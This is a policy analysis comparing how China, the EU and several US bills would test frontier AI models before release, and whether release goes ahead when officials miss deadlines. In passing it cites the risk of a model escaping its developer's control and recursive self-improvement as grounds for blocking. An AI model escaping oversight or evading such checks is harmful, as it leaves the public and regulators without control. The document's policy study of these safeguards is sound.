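The table compares both sets of rules with four American bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the other three, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which date from the second half of 2026. A dash marks a point that paper does not settle.

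| | China | EU | Hawley-Blumenthal | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Public launch of a service that can influence opinion | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations, plus the developer's size | Release of an advanced model | Internal or outside use of a frontier model |
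| **Who tests** | The company, then officials | The developer; officials may test too | Energy Department | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside companies |
| **Length** | No fixed limit | No waiting period | No fixed limit | No waiting period for each model | — | — |
| **If officials haven't finished** | Launch stays blocked | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead if the developer has cooperated | Release goes ahead | Release stays blocked | — |
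| **Who may block** | Cyberspace Administration | European Commission | Nobody, once the developer complies | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
| **Internal use** | Not covered | Mostly not covered | Not covered by the release ban | Covered by the developer's own safety framework | — | Covered |
| **Appeal** | General administrative law | Request for reassessment; EU courts | General administrative law | — | — | "Due process" promised |

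### China's filing before public launch

China's system comes closest to a licence. Seven government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice covers nearly every chatbot.

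The company tests its own service, or hires someone to do it, and sends a report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials there run more tests and pass the file to the national office in Beijing. If the national office accepts it, the service gets a filing number and a place on a public list. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model needs only a simpler local registration.

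China's cybersecurity standards committee published the pass marks in February 2024, and a national standard built on them took effect in November 2025. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail.

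The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. They concern the text a service produces, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at hacking.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, 238 of them in that year, and the total had passed 600 by November 2025. The 2024 rate was between four and five a week, while UK AISI has tested about 15 models a year. China can process so many partly because the standard is public, as with FIPS 140. But checking answers against a list is also much easier than finding out whether a model can break into a network, so the American window couldn't come close to this speed by copying the procedure.

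The measures set no deadline for the security review, although the separate algorithm filing has one of 30 working days from the receipt of complete papers. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its first application had failed for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. A company can't launch its service while it waits for approval.

Chinese developers still release strong models every few weeks, probably partly because the filing covers a public service, and a company doesn't seem to repeat the whole process each time it improves the model behind it. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't address an accident inside a laboratory, like OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

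### What the EU requires before a model goes on sale

The European Union's AI Act gives officials information before a release and strong powers after it, but imposes no waiting period. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission can receive the notice before training ends.

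The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power but seems equally capable. After six months, a developer may ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

Developers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

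Most leading developers also signed the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, although Meta refused. A signatory gives the EU's AI Office a full safety report by the day it puts a model on the market. The office can accept the report up to 15 working days late if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries, whereas OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal.

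Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion, which is more than the assumed cost of a forced withdrawal in the earlier example. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

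A European official therefore learns that a powerful model is coming and may read a report on it, but doesn't normally get to use it before release. This delays developers much less than a window does. It also means that the first independent test may happen after millions of people have the model, and a recall is useless once a developer has published the weights.

The EU AI Act applies mainly when a developer puts a model on the market, so internal use is mostly not covered. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on similarly light rules that require developers to write, follow and publish safety frameworks. The newest US bills go well beyond such rules.

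### Testing by the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would assign testing to the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and so has secure buildings and staff with clearances. The department would have 90 days to set up a programme, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, and a developer that broke the rules would owe at least $1 million a day. OpenAI takes in more than $100 million a day, so the minimum fine would do little to deter it.

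The Senate bill bars a developer from releasing a model unless the developer takes part in the programme and hands over what the department asks for, which may include the weights. It does not require a good result before release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported a stricter rule, that no system could go on sale until it met the bill's safety criteria.

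The senators seem to have meant the programme as a first step, since the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a supportive analysis from an institute that warns about superintelligence, notes that the options could include licensing and nationalisation.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day the senators introduced it. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

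### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took a different approach in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed as H.R. 9925 in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill was introduced on 23 July, only seven weeks after the first discussion draft.

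The July text mostly examines developers instead of individual models. Its duties depend on size, measured over the previous three years.

| | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus assessment by a licensed verifier |

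A company must pass both thresholds to count as large or very large, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion on research but sold nothing would be neither, even if it were training the most dangerous model in the country. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. They must consider improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and chips, but those improvements make a dangerous model cheaper to train, which is normally a reason to lower a threshold.

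The verifiers would be private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. Each would propose its own tests, and officials would license it only if they judged the tests adequate. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a good reason to be strict, whereas Common Criteria laboratories, which companies choose, often have an incentive to be lenient.

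The verifiers would apply a vague standard. They would have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk", which is broadly the chance that it contributes to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Nobody knows how to estimate the benefits or the risk very well, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions.

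The bill addresses two gaps in the executive order. It treats some changes to a released model, including publishing its weights, as "substantial modifications" that require new disclosures. It also requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally, though they would still make that decision themselves.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim et al., 2026) reports that the November revision added a category of risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. Trahan released this version without Obernolte, so the bill lost its most prominent Republican. The bill still has no binding federal safety standards.

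### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It would create a true licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on independent organisations for testing. In September, Schiff had called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

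Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act) on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Maloy is a Republican, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three 2026 bills with sponsors from both parties.

Under SAFE AI, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies' own staff used them. This testing would cover the stage at which most of the summer's accidents happened. The evaluators could follow a model's development over months rather than having to learn everything about it in the last 30 days, but they might grow too close to the engineers they work with. The bill would also make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions.

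CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve or the resources used to develop them, and it could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers are much broader than a pre-release window because they cover what a company may build as well as when it may sell.

Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. With that delay, the law would probably first apply to models its drafters had never seen. For example, a law passed 18 months before this December would have predated Anthropic's announcement of Mythos by ten months.

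None of the 2026 bills is likely to pass in its present form. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They may find it easier to pass legislation under a Democratic majority. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, set out six principles for frontier AI legislation in October (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The president could still veto any bill that Congress passes.

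Unlike earlier proposals, all three bills also leave stronger state laws in place. A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block models and banned state rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The July version of FRONTIER would also have overridden state safeguards, which Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Keeping state laws protects the public if the federal system starts late or works badly, but developers could face two authorities able to stop the same model. California's November proposals include their own emergency shutdowns.

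### Government testers or private ones

The bills disagree most clearly about who should test models. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, defends private verifiers on the ground that adequate tests don't exist yet. It argues that small independent groups do much of the best work on measuring AI risks, and that a licensing system would bring them money and talent.

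Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* replies that there is no private market for this work yet and that building one will take time. It proposes that the government do the testing at first, hand it over gradually, and keep the power to act itself. Khan similarly argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry.

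The case for government testing seems stronger for the next few years, at least for hacking and weapons, where testers need classified information. Private verifiers could still do much of the auditing. They may get customers before Congress acts, because the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### When time runs out

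On 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint for a federal law. The blueprint goes further than the order because it would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. But CAISI couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release it anyway.

Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that this requirement binds only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. An understaffed centre would miss many deadlines, and developers could release their models each time it did. Even if CAISI finished a test on time, the developer would still decide whether to release the model. The blueprint relies on liability to discourage reckless releases, but Khan notes that it states this as a single principle and leaves Congress to write a workable rule.

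The default on expiry is a choice between two mistakes. If release goes ahead, the public may get a dangerous model that another week of testing would have caught. If it stays blocked, a safe model sits unused while officials finish. Let *r* be the chance that finishing the test would prevent a disaster, *H* the cost of the disaster, *c* the cost of each day's delay and *D* the extra days needed. Blocking is the better default when

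*r* × *H* > *c* × *D*.

The earlier upper estimate for GPT-5.6 was about $850 million for a 30-day delay, or $28 million a day, so two more weeks would cost about $400 million. Blocking would then make sense only if *r* is above 40% for a disaster that costs $1 billion, the property-damage threshold in the FRONTIER Act, or above 0.4% for one that costs $100 billion. The $28 million is one company's loss, and rivals would pick up some of those sales, so the overall cost is probably lower.

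This suggests that the default should depend on the model. Release could go ahead by default for a model that looks slightly better than those already on sale, and stay blocked by default for one that has completed a cyber range no other model could.

The default outcome when officials don't respond in time also affects how developers and officials behave. If the default is release, a developer gains by submitting late or sending incomplete paperwork. The encryption rule deals with this by starting the clock only when officials have a complete request. If the model stays blocked by default, officials can avoid a hard decision by not responding.

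American law already has compromises between these approaches. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they have to persuade a court to block the merger. A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration orders a hold. In both cases the company can go ahead by default, but officials can still stop something that alarms them.

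OpenAI's blueprint copies the deadline from this kind of system but omits the power to stop a release. A deadline is reasonable if the evaluator can order a short hold and give its reasons, but without that power, the developer can wait for the deadline to pass and then release the model.

### The danger of an open-ended veto

A licence with no deadline has the opposite fault of encouraging delay. People blame officials for a disaster they allowed, but hardly anyone notices when a useful model arrives four months late, so an unsure official will tend to ask for one more test. The official will always have a defensible reason to ask, because testers can never prove that a model lacks an ability.

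A veto is also useful to people who don't care about safety. When the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, it could threaten the company's contracts. An administration with open-ended power over releases could threaten all of the company's sales without refusing a release, because it could keep testing the model.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers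 could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

This is narrower than Anthropic's position in June. Khan says the company then proposed testing modelled on aviation, with a government able to block or reverse releases that failed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and suspects that business interests won. Anthropic said the draft reflects the framework it published in June.

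Hashim seems right about the word "imminent", because a month of testing can show that a model is unusually good at hacking but rarely that an attack is about to happen. Still, Anthropic's wish for a high bar is understandable, since it had recently lost two models for weeks over a jailbreak that apparently gave attackers nothing new.

A compromise would let officials order a short hold on fairly weak evidence but require much stronger evidence to extend it. No version of this works without rules on how officials use the power, and the proposals contain most of the rules needed.

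**Published criteria.** The FRONTIER Act would require officials to adopt their rules through the ordinary federal process of publishing a draft, taking comments and explaining the result. Khan wants the same process for any body that updates its own standards, because a public process makes it harder for the companies with the best engineers to shape the rules in private.

The wording would need care, because FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model". That exclusion wouldn't have helped Anthropic in June, when its best argument was that rival foundation models gave the same help as Fable. The company might have done better with another part of the definition, which covers help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available".

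A law could set one time limit for testing and another for an emergency order. The order would lapse at the end of its limit unless officials renewed it and gave their reasons. The satellite rules already work roughly like this.

OpenAI's blueprint would let developers redact published safety reports to protect security and trade secrets. Khan objects that those categories could cover almost anything. She proposes that developers also file a complete, confidential copy with a regulator, which could check what they removed. It would also be useful for officials who block a model to give its developer the full reasons and publish a summary.

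**Court review.** *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, promises "due process" alongside "targeted emergency authority". A right to go to court is of little use unless the court acts quickly. Anthropic got Fable back after 19 days, when an ordinary lawsuit would barely have started. A judge could examine classified test results in private, but judges tend to defer to officials on national security, as the Washington court did over Anthropic's designation.

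All three recent bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which ordered the Fable ban. A House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call. If Congress passed both kinds of law, it would have to settle which department a developer should obey and whether the older export powers still applied. If they did, the Commerce Secretary could bypass the new procedure and its protections by sending another letter.

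### The First Amendment

A developer could argue that requiring a licence to release a model violates the First Amendment's free speech protections. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish, known as prior restraints. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, partly because it gave officials too much discretion. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court could rule again.

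Model weights look less like speech than source code does, because people don't read them. Courts have also allowed limits on what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function. The government could defend a rule about a model's hacking ability on similar grounds, but a rule about a chatbot's political answers, like China's, would almost certainly fail in an American court.

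The developer's argument is probably strongest when it wants to publish weights for anyone to study, and weaker when it sells access to a model on its own computers. If courts treated a release as speech, they might apply *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under that ruling, a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and must go to court and bear the burden of proof to stop a film. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would be the most vulnerable to such a challenge. Its drafters could reduce the risk by adopting the *Freedman* rules in advance, but the government would then need better evidence than Lutnick's first letter contained.
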